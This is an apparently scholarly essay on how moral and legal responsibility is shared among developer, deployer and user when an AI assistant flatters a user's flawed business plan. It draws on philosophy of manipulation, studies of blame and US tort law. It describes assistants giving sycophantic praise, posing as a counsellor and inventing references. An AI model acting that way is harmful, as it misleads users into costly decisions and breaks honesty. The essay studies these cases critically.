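Renzo rejects the objection that Bianca's reasons aren't really her own because Al uses her like a tool. He replies that nobody is the ultimate source of their own reasons, since everyone responds to the world as it appears to them. Bianca would have acted differently if she had understood her situation better, but this is true in all three versions. She also doesn't know that she is attacking an innocent man, which may be a good excuse, but it excuses her equally whether Al lied or the lighting misled her.

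Dana has a similar excuse. She told her brother what she believed, and if she had good reason to believe it, she may deserve little blame. But she would have had the same excuse if an honest accountant had misread her figures, or if she had happened to count passers-by during an unusually busy week. She is excused because her mistake was reasonable, and manipulation is only one cause of reasonable mistakes.

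### How liability can shift when responsibility does not

Renzo accepts Buss's argument that the act is equally Bianca's own in all three versions, and concedes that she is equally responsible. He still thinks that Al's lie matters, because it affects her liability. A person is liable to bear a cost if making her bear it wouldn't wrong her. According to Renzo's pre-emption principle, a manipulator's liability can take the place of his victim's when three conditions hold:

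- The victim acts on apparent reasons that don't match her actual reasons.
- The manipulator intentionally produced this mismatch by interfering with her deliberation.
- He acted culpably or recklessly.

The manipulator, rather than the victim, is then liable to bear at least some of the costs of the victim's act, but only if making the manipulator bear them would achieve whatever justifies imposing them on someone, such as saving Clint's life.

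Renzo defends the principle by appealing to what Al owes Bianca. Al broke his duty not to mislead her, and he made things worse by leading her to break her own serious duty not to harm innocent people. Someone who breaks a duty normally has to make up for it, and Al can do this by taking on the harm that his lie would otherwise bring on her. So if Clint can save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he should kill Al. If he attacks Bianca instead, perhaps because he doesn't know about Al's plot, she is allowed to use Al as a shield.

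If Clint can save himself only by killing Bianca, she is liable after all, just as she would be if the lighting had misled her. Al still owes her protection, but he cannot provide it. The same would be true of Dana if the developer had gone bankrupt. The developer would still owe her something, but she could no longer point to the developer when her brother asked for his money.

### How much of the cost shifts

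The manipulator doesn't have to bear every burden that results from his lie. Renzo asks what the victim would be liable for if her apparent reasons had been real. She bears those burdens, and the manipulator bears the rest. If Clint really had been about to set off a bomb, Bianca would have owed nothing for attacking him, so Al bears the whole burden of defending Clint.

Two further stories show that a manipulated person can remain liable for part or even most of the harm. In one, Bianca could shoot Clint but instead throws a grenade that will also severely injure Dan, an innocent bystander. Nothing Al told her justified endangering Dan, so she is liable for the burden of protecting him. In the other, Al falsely tells Bianca that she can save her new dress from a coffee stain only by giving Clint a push. She instead throws a heavy object that will severely injure him. Bianca is liable for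 more than Al is, because her response would have been outrageous even if Al had been telling the truth. Othello likewise can't blame Iago for everything, since attempting to kill his wife would have been wrong even if she had been unfaithful.

Now suppose Dana repeated the assistant's verdict to her brother accurately, and he lent her $30,000 because of it. If the plan had been as strong as she thought, her assurance would have been true and she would have done nothing wrong in giving it. When Renzo's conditions hold, the manipulator should therefore bear the whole $30,000. But suppose she had also falsely claimed that an accountant had checked the plan, and that her brother would have lent her only $20,000 without this claim. The assistant's praise gave her no reason to lie, so she should bear the extra $10,000.

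Dana may also have to repay the loan simply because she promised to. In that case, Renzo's principle leaves her debt in place but gives her a claim against the manipulator for what the false praise cost her.

*Defensive and Remedial Liability* supports drawing conclusions about a loan from cases of killing in self-defence. It argues that the same or very similar moral considerations explain both who is liable to defensive harm and who is liable to pay remedies. Renzo also applies his principle to ordinary losses. For example, someone who manipulates a customer into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes the customer the extra cost. Money is in some ways an easier case than Bianca's because people can divide a payment, unlike a death.

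### Is the principle needed?

An obvious objection is that we don't need a special principle to explain why Al should bear the burden. He is guilty of plotting to have Clint killed and Bianca isn't, so he should bear it even if he has no duty to her.

Renzo replies that Al has wronged two people, and is liable both for plotting against Clint and for misleading Bianca. To separate the two wrongs, Renzo imagines that Al has good but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Al worries that Bianca might not act on that evidence, so he falsely tells her that the explosion would kill someone she cares about. On Jeff McMahan's influential view, a person's responsibility for a threat depends on how likely and how serious the unjust harm is, given their evidence. Al and Bianca could then be equally responsible for the threat to Clint. Even so, it seems that Al rather than Bianca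 should bear the burden, because he manipulated her.

Renzo admits that not everyone will share this intuition. He also thinks the principle would be worth having even if it never changed a verdict, because it would explain something that other views leave out. This is convincing in Dana's case. The developer may have no direct connection with her brother, but it has one with Dana, and her claim against it can explain why it should cover his loss even if he has no claim of his own.

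### Intention and recklessness

Dana clearly acted on apparent reasons that didn't match her real ones. It is harder to say whether anyone produced the mismatch intentionally. The developer may have done so in the planned version, but it had no such aim in the other three.

Even in the planned version, the developer wanted to keep Dana subscribed, and her assurance to her brother was a side effect. Renzo's remarks about Dan suggest how to deal with such side effects. He thinks Al's liability for Dan's injury depends at least partly on whether Al could reasonably have foreseen that Bianca might overreact. The developer of a small-business assistant could easily have foreseen Dana's assurance, because people who hope to open a restaurant often borrow from relatives and tell them what an adviser said.

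Renzo considers a broader principle that doesn't require intention but does require the person who misleads someone to act culpably or recklessly. In his example, Al jokes to Bianca that Clint is about to set off a bomb, knowing that she will get the joke. Esther overhears it, takes it seriously and tries to kill Clint. Al didn't manipulate Esther, but he was reckless to say it where she could hear, so he is liable under the broader principle. Renzo is "somewhat inclined" to accept this principle but leaves defending it for another occasion.

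The table shows whether the cost of the brother's loan shifts from Dana to the developer under each principle.

| Version | Pre-emption principle | Broader principle |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Yes, if the developer meant to give users false confidence | Yes |
| Known | No | Yes, if the risk was unjustified |
| Unchecked | No | Only if failing to test was culpable |
| Checked | No | No |

Renzo's own defence of the narrower principle gives good reason to accept the broader one. Al must make up for his lie because he broke a duty to Bianca. If people also have a duty not to recklessly expose others to false beliefs about serious matters, someone who breaks that duty should have to make up for it too. The case against the developer in the known version is stronger than the case against the joker. Esther only overheard the joker's remark, which was meant for someone else, while the developer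 offered its assistant to people who wanted advice and knew that the assistant flattered them.

Recklessness can therefore probably substitute for intention, whether or not it makes the known version a case of manipulation. If nobody was reckless or otherwise culpable, as in the checked version, Dana is in the same position as someone misled by an honest mistake. She may still have an excuse, but she can't use Renzo's argument to shift the loss to the developer.

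### Seven experiments on blame

People tend to hold manipulated agents less responsible. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States, to find out which feature of manipulation has this effect.

They wrote six stories in which a person or thing influences someone, who then causes another person's death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him desperate to kill someone, and he jumps up and knocks over the table, which sends a man called Cedric backwards onto the asphalt. In versions without manipulation, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, or the tourist drops one by accident.

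Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far each of the two people was morally responsible, acted freely, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these ratings into a single score. The table shows the second person's score when the first person had the feature being tested and when they did not. It covers the versions in which the second person acted most deliberately.

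| Feature of the first person or thing | With it | Without it | Significant effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation, instead of an animal, object or robot | 3.52 | 5.74 | Yes |
| Being human | 2.75 | 2.77 | No |
| Acting on purpose | 3.63 | 3.96 | No |
| Foreseeing the second person's act | 4.20 | 3.92 | No |
| Intending the second person's act | 5.47 | 5.83 | Yes |
| Also intending the death | 4.87 | 5.44 | Yes |
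| Bypassing the second person's reasoning, instead of changing the surroundings | 3.63 | 5.42 | Yes |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the second person's conduct also changed between experiments. In the experiment on being human, for example, the second person kills by accident.

Bypassing meant using something like a mind-controlling drug or a subliminal signal. In the comparison version, the tourist still wants Cedric dead, but drops a nut because he knows the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants held both men responsible, with average scores of 5.90 for the tourist and 5.42 for the businessman, so they evidently didn't think that one man's guilt meant the other wasn't responsible.

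Intentions had a smaller effect, and it worked in both directions. When the second person intended the death, participants also tended to hold the first less responsible, although the second couldn't have influenced what the first had already done. This suggests that part of the effect comes from sharing an outcome with someone else who wants it, rather than from manipulation. Only the two experiments that involved bypassing showed the first person's conduct affecting the second's score significantly more than the reverse.

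Murray and Lombrozo's explanation is that people judge responsibility partly by how firmly an outcome depends on someone's mind. A person who intends a result will find another way to reach it if the first fails, as Romeo would find a way around a wall to reach Juliet. The result then depends more on that person's plans and less on anyone else's. Bypassing does the most to weaken the victim's connection with the result, because what she does no longer depends on her normal desires and deliberation.

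De Marco and Cyr point out a problem with comparing the drugged businessman to the scalded one. The drug turns a presumably normal man into someone who wants to kill, while the scalded man is already willing to kill to avoid hot coffee. Participants may have excused the drugged man because he had changed so much, regardless of who caused the change. De Marco and Cyr raise this problem for the comparison between a manipulator and a natural event, but the same difference affects the experiment on bypassing.

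### What the experiments predict for flattery

Flattery doesn't bypass a person's mind, so the largest effect in the experiments is unlikely to reduce Dana's responsibility. In the known version of her case, the developer foresaw that users would act on flattery but didn't intend it, and foresight made no significant difference in the experiments. The planned version is closer to intending another person's act, which lowered the score by only about 0.4 points, averaged over all the versions tested. Even this comparison favors Dana, because the developer didn't specifically intend her to reassure her brother.

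People might still judge Dana leniently because she didn't foresee the loss. Participants gave people who acted on purpose without foreseeing the death average scores of about 3.6 to 4.1, close to the middle of the scale, whether or not the first person had acted on purpose or foreseen anything. Leniency toward Dana would be consistent with Buss's argument that her ignorance matters more than its source.

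Participants in the experiments judged strangers in bizarre stories about killing, and none of the experiments tested flattery, bad advice or financial loss. How people assign blame also doesn't establish who deserves it. But the results suggest that people who hear Dana's story would not excuse her simply because someone had manipulated her.

### Less responsible without being excused

Philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility have traditionally tried to show that someone whose mind has been reprogrammed isn't responsible at all. Todd (2011), in *A new approach to manipulation arguments*, argues that they need only show that manipulation makes the victim less responsible, a claim that is harder to deny.

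Todd's argument isn't about flattery, but the possibility of partial responsibility matters for Dana too. If manipulation affects her responsibility at all, it is more likely to reduce it than to remove it. But if her act was just as much her own, what would reduce her responsibility?

De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe several answers. Harry Frankfurt held that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice makes no difference to how freely someone acts. Montminy and Tinney hold that a manipulated killer deserves less blame because it was harder for him to do the right thing, which they measure by how rarely he would have refrained from killing in similar situations. By the same measure, if Dana would usually have noticed the problem with the rent but would rarely have noticed it after reading praise, the praise made it harder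 for her to warn her brother. This is a plausible reason to blame her less, but it isn't specific to manipulation, because an honest accountant's mistake could have made it just as hard.

Some philosophers do think that it matters in itself whether another agent was in control. Robyn Repko Waller, for example, holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless she had arranged this herself. De Marco and Cyr raise several problems for such views:

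- Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, wakes up with a killer's values because psychologists implanted them overnight, and she kills a neighbour. Natalie undergoes the same change in a freak electromagnetic storm. Neither seems responsible, but nobody manipulated Natalie.
- The psychologists may go to the wrong address and alter Sally by mistake, or she may kill a neighbour they had no interest in. She seems no more responsible than before, although nobody intended what she did.
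- An incompetent surgeon may produce a killer by sheer luck. The victim seems to have the same excuse, but the surgeon had very little control over the result.
- Carl has given up snacks, and a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that make him want one. He can easily resist, and usually does. Waller's view has no way of explaining why Carl's excuse is so much weaker than Sally's.

These problems affect Dana's case even more than Sally's. Dana's assurance to her brother was a side effect that no one at the company had in mind, and she could resist the praise more easily than Sally could resist new values. So if responsibility depends on the manipulator's intentions, Dana is less responsible in the planned version at most, and perhaps only slightly.

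The main rival view excuses people for acting on attitudes that someone or something significantly changed by bypassing their control over their own minds. This gives plausible results for Natalie and for the psychologists' mistakes. It doesn't excuse Dana, because flattery left her in control of her own mind. De Marco and Cyr don't claim that views focused on the manipulator are hopeless, since every existing view has some implausible results. But neither approach gives a flattered user much of an excuse beyond the fact that she was misled.

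### Harm to Dana and harm to her brother

Dana was entitled to risk her own savings by opening the restaurant, so the main question about her loss is whether she must bear all of it, not whether to blame her. On Renzo's view, she has a claim against whoever culpably misled her, but only for what the false praise cost her. If she lost $80,000, including $15,000 on imported tiles that even a sound plan wouldn't have justified, she should bear the cost of the tiles herself. She may have no claim at all if she would have opened anyway, unless the assistant owed her a warning. Courts have their own rules for reducing compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

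Dana may have been reasonable to risk her own money on the assistant's answer, but she needed to take more care when vouching for it to her brother, who lost money he had lent her. He trusted her and had no chance to judge the answer himself. Being misled doesn't excuse her for overstating her confidence or hiding where it came from. If she had told him "An app says it's a strong plan, but nobody else has looked at it", he could have asked someone else or lent her less.

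How responsible a manipulated user is depends on what she knew. A user who has never heard of flattering chatbots might reasonably pass on an answer that looks impartial. A startup founder on Reddit tested ChatGPT with bad ideas and found that it supported all of them, so he could not reasonably do the same. If he then used its praise to reassure an investor, the manipulation would not explain his false assurance, because he would have known that the praise was worthless.

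Excusing Dana can also leave a different person with the loss in each case. If nobody compensates her for her savings, she bears a loss from a risk she chose to take. But if neither she nor the developer repays her brother, he bears a loss he risked only because he believed her. So even if she deserves no blame for assuring him, she may still owe him the money when the developer can't pay or doesn't have to.

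## Dividing moral responsibility among developer, deployer and user

The developer's training, the deployer's instruction and Dana's own decisions all helped cause the losses. Deciding who is more responsible requires grounds for comparing them, and the usual grounds give different answers.

### Grounds for holding someone responsible

People commonly judge responsibility for a harm by how much someone contributed to it, what they knew, whether they could have prevented it, whether they profited and what their role required. The table applies these grounds to Dana's own loss in the known version, where the developer released the model even though its tests had shown flattery. It assumes that the deployer wanted a friendly tone and never checked how its instruction affected the advice.

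| Ground | Order, most responsible first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | No clear order | The loss depended on all three |
| Knowledge of the flattery | Developer, deployer, Dana | The developer had test results, the deployer knew its own instruction, and Dana saw only the answer |
| Power to prevent the loss | Dana, deployer, developer | Dana could refuse to sign the lease and the deployer could delete two words, but the developer would have had to retrain the model or delay it |
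| Benefit | Developer and deployer, then Dana | The companies earned money from the app, while Dana lost hers |
| Role | Deployer, developer, Dana | The deployer sold business advice, the developer supplied a general model, and Dana was the customer |

Measuring causal contributions doesn't settle how to divide responsibility, because each party's share can depend on the order in which the causes are added. In the earlier worked example, the model flattered people with flawed plans 22% of the time, but would have done so only about 4% of the time without the approval reward. Suppose the deployer's instruction to "be encouraging" raises the rate from 22% to 40% with the reward, but would raise it only from 4% to 10% without it. If we add the approval reward first and the instruction second, each accounts for 18 of the 36 extra percentage points, so the developer's share is half. In the other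 order, the instruction accounts for 6 points and the reward for 30, so the developer's share is five sixths. The developer acted first, but it could foresee that deployers would ask for encouragement, so the order in time doesn't settle which figure is right. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* argues more generally that the leading theories of causation can't capture the causal differences that matter morally.

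*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) avoids this problem by using causation only as a threshold. Anyone whose acts or omissions helped cause an outcome can be responsible for it, and how responsible they are depends on how far they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This explains why the power to prevent a loss doesn't by itself make someone very responsible for it. Dana could have saved her money by not signing the lease, but she didn't know she had a reason to refuse.

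Benefit is the weakest ground for assigning responsibility. Dana's landlord profited from her lease but had nothing to do with the flattery. Still, a company that earns more from flattery has a motive to ignore it, and it may be fair for those who profit from a risky product to help pay for the accidents it causes. Role matters mainly because it affects what someone should have known and done. In Thompson's example, an oil executive may contribute less to a spill than the workers on the rig, yet still be one of its most important causes because he neglected his duty.

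### Many hands

Thompson's main subject is large organisations, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. This is the problem of many hands. At Dana's developer, one team may have added the approval reward, another set its weight and a third run the tests, while a manager fixed the release date. Each of them has an excuse, but Thompson thinks such excuses often fail:

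- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one person, it would also excuse each possible replacement, so nobody could ever be responsible.
- "I didn't know." Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. A manager need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable.
- "I had no choice." This usually means that someone had to choose between unattractive options. Competition might have forced the developer to release the model early, but it could still have warned deployers about the flattery.

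Thompson concedes that the damage can still be far greater than anything the individuals did wrong. He would therefore also hold people responsible for leaving a faulty process in place when they had the knowledge and power to change it. OpenAI's release process before its 2025 update may have been faulty in this way, because it had no test for sycophancy.

Both an organisation and its members can deserve criticism. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that people can condemn or fine a company either way.

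The same problem arises between companies. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), engineers, designers, service providers and others can each cite the system's complexity to play down their own part. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) also divides responsibility among developers, institutions and users, but denies that dividing responsibility dilutes it or makes everyone equally responsible.

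### The responsibility gap

Nobody at either company decided to call Dana's plan strong. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

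Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that holding the maker responsible would be unjust.

One reply is that people chose how the lift would learn, tested it and decided when to sell it. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is the main issue in Dana's case, because the developer's staff can be responsible for rewarding approval, skipping a test or releasing a model even if they did not choose any particular sentence it produced.

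Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't fail. But people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they don't know whom it will harm. A drunk driver, for example, can't predict which pedestrian he will hit. A developer whose tests show that its model often praises flawed plans knows enough to be responsible, even if it doesn't know which users will be harmed. It also has more control than the lift's maker, because a language model normally stays the same between updates, so the developer can test the exact model it releases.

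A responsibility gap may remain in the version where the developer tested for flattery and reduced it. Matthias's closest example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers reduced the chance of missing a cancer by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm can do serious harm, but Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best he could. When an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

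*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) rejects filling the gap by holding the model responsible, and leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which irrelevant details changed models' moral judgments. This is weak evidence on its own, since irrelevant details sway people's moral judgments too. Holding the assistant responsible would also be impractical, because it has no money to repay Dana and only people can retrain or withdraw it. Even if the model were responsible, the developer would be no less responsible for releasing it, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

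### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to locate, people may blame whoever was closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person blamed to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much cooling water was flowing, when the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading, but the press still blamed human error in its headlines.

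Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone and who faced possible criminal charges.

Dana is easy to blame for similar reasons. She wrote the plan, asked the question and signed the lease, and nothing on her screen showed how often the assistant praised flawed plans. But nobody had hired her to supervise the assistant, and the decision to open a restaurant was hers. She can be partly responsible for that decision even if people exaggerate her share.

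Operators don't always get the blame when a system fails. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, to form mostly right after a widely reported accident.

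### The developer

The developer's main decisions were what to reward, what to test and when to release the model. Its conduct was worst in the planned version, if false confidence was part of the plan. It was also seriously wrong in the known version, because the developer knew what users like Dana did not.

Failing to check for manipulation is less serious than knowing about it only if the developer's ignorance was honest. Thompson does not accept ignorance as an excuse when people maintain it so that they can deny knowledge later. A developer that avoids testing because it suspects what it would find is therefore not much better than one that has seen the results.

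An honest warning to deployers can reduce the developer's responsibility. Matthias says that an operating manual transfers control of a machine to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. Deployers could take precautions if the developer told them that the model praises about a fifth of flawed plans, and more when instructed to be encouraging.

### The deployer

A small firm that uses an assistant to sell business advice can't inspect how the developer trained the model, but it can paste in twenty bad business plans and compare the answers with and without its own instruction to the assistant. Because this test would take only an afternoon, the firm is negligent if it never runs it, even if it only meant the instruction to make the assistant sound friendly.

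Some deployers do much more than write an instruction. A deployer that trains the model further on its own users' ratings chooses an objective just as a developer does, and the same standards apply. Engagement targets can also make a deployer more responsible. Thompson says that executives who create strong incentives to work fast should expect people to compromise on safety. Similarly, a deployer that pays its staff according to how often users return should expect them to favour responses that praise users.

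The deployer also chooses the audience. Flattery usually does less harm to someone asking about a first novel than to someone asking about a loan. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* advises particular caution in settings such as mental health counselling, because distressing or otherwise negative material had the largest effect on models' moral judgments. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* also holds institutions responsible if they let unreliable answers into important work without a way to verify them.

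### The user

Whether Dana should have checked the answer depends partly on whether anything would have prompted her to. Klenk (2025) says in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that a system's apparent rationality can make people less vigilant even if they know it doesn't understand anything. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) add in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that chatbots usually give a single confident answer, rarely signal that it is open to debate, and leave users to challenge it.

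Telling Dana to ask an accountant is also less helpful than it sounds, since people may use such apps because they can't afford one. Matthias makes a similar point about the cancer system, which would be useless if an expert had to check every diagnosis. But Dana didn't need an expert to question whether every table would fill twice a night. She could have counted the customers at nearby restaurants. She was somewhat careless, though much less so than if she had received no advice.

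Dana would be more responsible if she had ignored a warning from the app that it praises many flawed plans. She would also be more responsible if she had asked only for encouragement and then lied to her brother by saying that an adviser had approved the plan.

Young or ill users may bear less responsibility. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has stopped taking medication and feels they are on a spiritual path. The assistant says it is proud of them. Someone in that state may be unable to judge the answer, so it would be harsh to blame them for trusting it.

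The companies may be more responsible in such cases, because they could have expected some users to be vulnerable. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 72% of American teenagers interacted with an AI companion in April and May 2025, so the maker of a companion app has good reason to expect that some of its users are young.

### Ranking the parties in the restaurant case

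Suppose Dana had never heard of flattering chatbots, and told her brother the plan was sound without mentioning the app. Suppose also that the deployer wanted a friendly tone but never tested its instruction. Because these facts are the same in all four versions, only the developer's responsibility differs between them.

| Version | Loss to Dana, most responsible first | Loss to her brother, most responsible first |
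|---|---|---|
| Planned | Developer, deployer, Dana | Developer, Dana, deployer |
| Known | Developer, deployer, Dana | Developer, Dana, deployer |
| Unchecked | Developer (narrowly), deployer, Dana | Dana, developer, deployer |
| Checked | Deployer, Dana, developer | Dana, deployer, developer |

The deployer is more responsible than Dana for her loss because it sold her an assessment that it had biased toward praise, while she asked an honest question. But Dana is more responsible for her brother's loss because she knew that he was relying on her word and could easily have told him where her confidence came from. The deployer could foresee only in a general way that users would repeat its advice to lenders.

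In the planned and known versions, the developer is most responsible for both losses because it knowingly exposed people to false confidence about serious decisions. This ranking is least clear for the brother's loss in the known version, where one could hold Dana most responsible because he trusted her and had no dealings with the developer. But Dana overlooked a risk, and knowingly taking one, as the developer did, is normally worse.

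In the unchecked version, nobody knew about the flattery. The developer bears slightly more responsibility than the deployer for Dana's loss, because approval training is well known to encourage flattery and the developer was better equipped to test for it. Dana bears the most responsibility for her brother's loss because she owed him care directly.

The developer may bear no responsibility in the checked version, if it did as much as one could reasonably ask. Ranking first on this list doesn't mean that someone did something terrible. Dana is the most responsible for her brother's loss, but her fault was modest, and she might not have been at fault if she had told him that the praise came from an app. Someone low on the list may also have to pay. Dana, for example, may have to repay the loan because she promised to.

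If one company were both developer and deployer, it would answer for both sets of decisions.

### When the deployer alters an open model

In a variant of the checked version, the developer has published the model for anyone to download, and the deployer trains its own copy on users' ratings until it praises almost every plan. The developer can't withdraw that copy the way OpenAI withdrew its update in 2025.

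The deployer is now the most responsible for Dana's loss, because it chose the objective that produced the flattery. If it knew the result or wanted it, it also becomes more responsible than Dana for her brother's loss. Similarly, in the Uber crash, Volvo had equipped the car with safety features that would probably have stopped it, but Uber's software disabled them, so it would be odd to blame Volvo first.

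A developer can still be responsible for a model it published after a deployer trains it further. Approval training multiplies the flattery a model already produces, so the deployer's training does far more damage if the published model flatters people. A developer that knew this and published the model anyway can't excuse itself by saying that it later lost control, because it chose to give up control. It had more reason to test the model before publishing it, since it couldn't fix the deployer's copy afterwards.

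### Whom users blame

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had each used a language model at least five times in the past month. Participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 scenarios and, if they saw manipulation, said who was responsible for it.

Whom participants blamed depended on the scenario. When an assistant posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 said nobody was responsible. When an assistant gave academic references that it had probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

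In the flattery scenario, an assistant praised a user extravagantly while guessing their IQ. Six participants held the user responsible, and one complained that users "just blindly trust" the model. Yet only 17 of the 34 participants recognised the reply as manipulative, which suggests flattery is harder to spot than one might expect.

These counts show what participants believe about responsibility, and those beliefs could be mistaken. The participants saw conversations, not the companies' training decisions or test results. If they had seen only Dana's screen, they could not have told the four versions of her case apart. Shi and colleagues conclude that human organisations should be accountable, despite the number of participants who blamed the model.

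Whom people blame also depends on how they see the chatbot, though their view of it doesn't change what anyone did. Kieserman and colleagues cite earlier findings that users may blame the company when a chatbot provides customer service. Public discussion of Microsoft's chatbot Tay sometimes blamed the bot itself or hostile users. In their own study of Character.AI, where users create chatbots for other people to talk to, Kieserman and colleagues found no clear consensus on whether the platform, the creators or the users were responsible for unwanted replies.

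The sample was small and young, and people might judge a real loss differently from an imagined one. A larger survey could measure opinion better, but it couldn't show who deserves blame. If most people blamed Dana, she might be responsible, or she might be in a moral crumple zone. Their opinion could still affect what happens to her because, as Elish warns, people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

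## How courts and regulators divide liability

If Dana sued the developer and the deployer, the court would consider whether the assistant was defective, whether the companies took reasonable care, and whether their failings caused her loss. It wouldn't need a theory of manipulation. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have issued a final judgment on these questions in a case about a flattering assistant. Judges have made preliminary rulings and some defendants have settled, but most of the plaintiffs' claims about approval and engagement have not been proven in court.

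### Defects, warnings and reasonable care

Liability rules vary between US states, but suits over chatbots tend to rely on the same few claims.

A design defect claim concerns the product itself. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In California, the plaintiff can also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For Dana's assistant, the alternative could be the same model trained with more weight on accuracy. In the earlier worked example, halving that weight more than doubled the rate of flattery, so a developer that had chosen the lower weight would struggle to argue that no better design was available. The developer's motives matter little, so the claim would be much the same in the planned, known and unchecked versions. In the checked version, the developer could reply that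 it had already adopted the safer design.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. A warning that the assistant can make mistakes might not be enough if the company knew that most of those mistakes flattered the user.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care and did not act as a reasonably careful company would have. This claim would be strongest in the planned and known versions. In the unchecked version, it would depend on showing that careful developers test for flattery, which is easier to argue now than it was before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

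Unlike most of the current plaintiffs, Dana has suffered only a financial loss. Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, and many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. She might do better under consumer protection law or with a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which covers false information that a business carelessly gives people to rely on. Her brother would find a misrepresentation claim difficult, because courts usually limit it to people the business meant its information to reach.

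### When the user acts last

The user's own action is often the last event before a loss. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could respond that the decision to wait was his.

A plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's failing, and that it was a foreseeable result. A later act by someone else can relieve the defendant of liability if it was extraordinary enough to count as a superseding cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, though many now make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

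Foreseeability is the easier part for Dana to prove, because people ask whether a business plan is sound when they are thinking of acting on it. It would be harder to prove that a candid answer would have stopped her, since she may already have been set on opening the business.

If both sides were at fault, most states reduce the plaintiff's compensation by her share of the fault, a rule called comparative fault. California applies it however large her share is, while Florida normally gives her nothing in a negligence case if she was more than 50% at fault. Suppose Dana had a recoverable loss of $80,000. The shares of fault below are invented.

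| Dana's share | Developer's share | Deployer's share | Dana recovers in California | Dana recovers in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 40% | 25% | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| 55% | 30% | 15% | $36,000 | Nothing |

The rules also differ if the deployer goes bankrupt. With the shares in the first row, California would make the developer pay the whole $52,000, because it holds defendants jointly liable for economic losses. Florida would usually make the developer pay only its own $32,000 share.

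Shares of liability have to add up to 100%, so Dana's would fall if a jury gave the developer a larger share for planning the flattery. That may be a reasonable way to divide damages, but the percentages don't measure how blameworthy she is.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed them to seem human and to keep young users engaged, and had not warned of the dangers. The company denied liability and argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech.

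In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

Flattery is hard to classify under this distinction because the sentence praising Dana's menu expresses an opinion, but the decision to reward praise in training is a design choice. Under Conway's approach, Dana would do better to challenge the training than the sentence itself.

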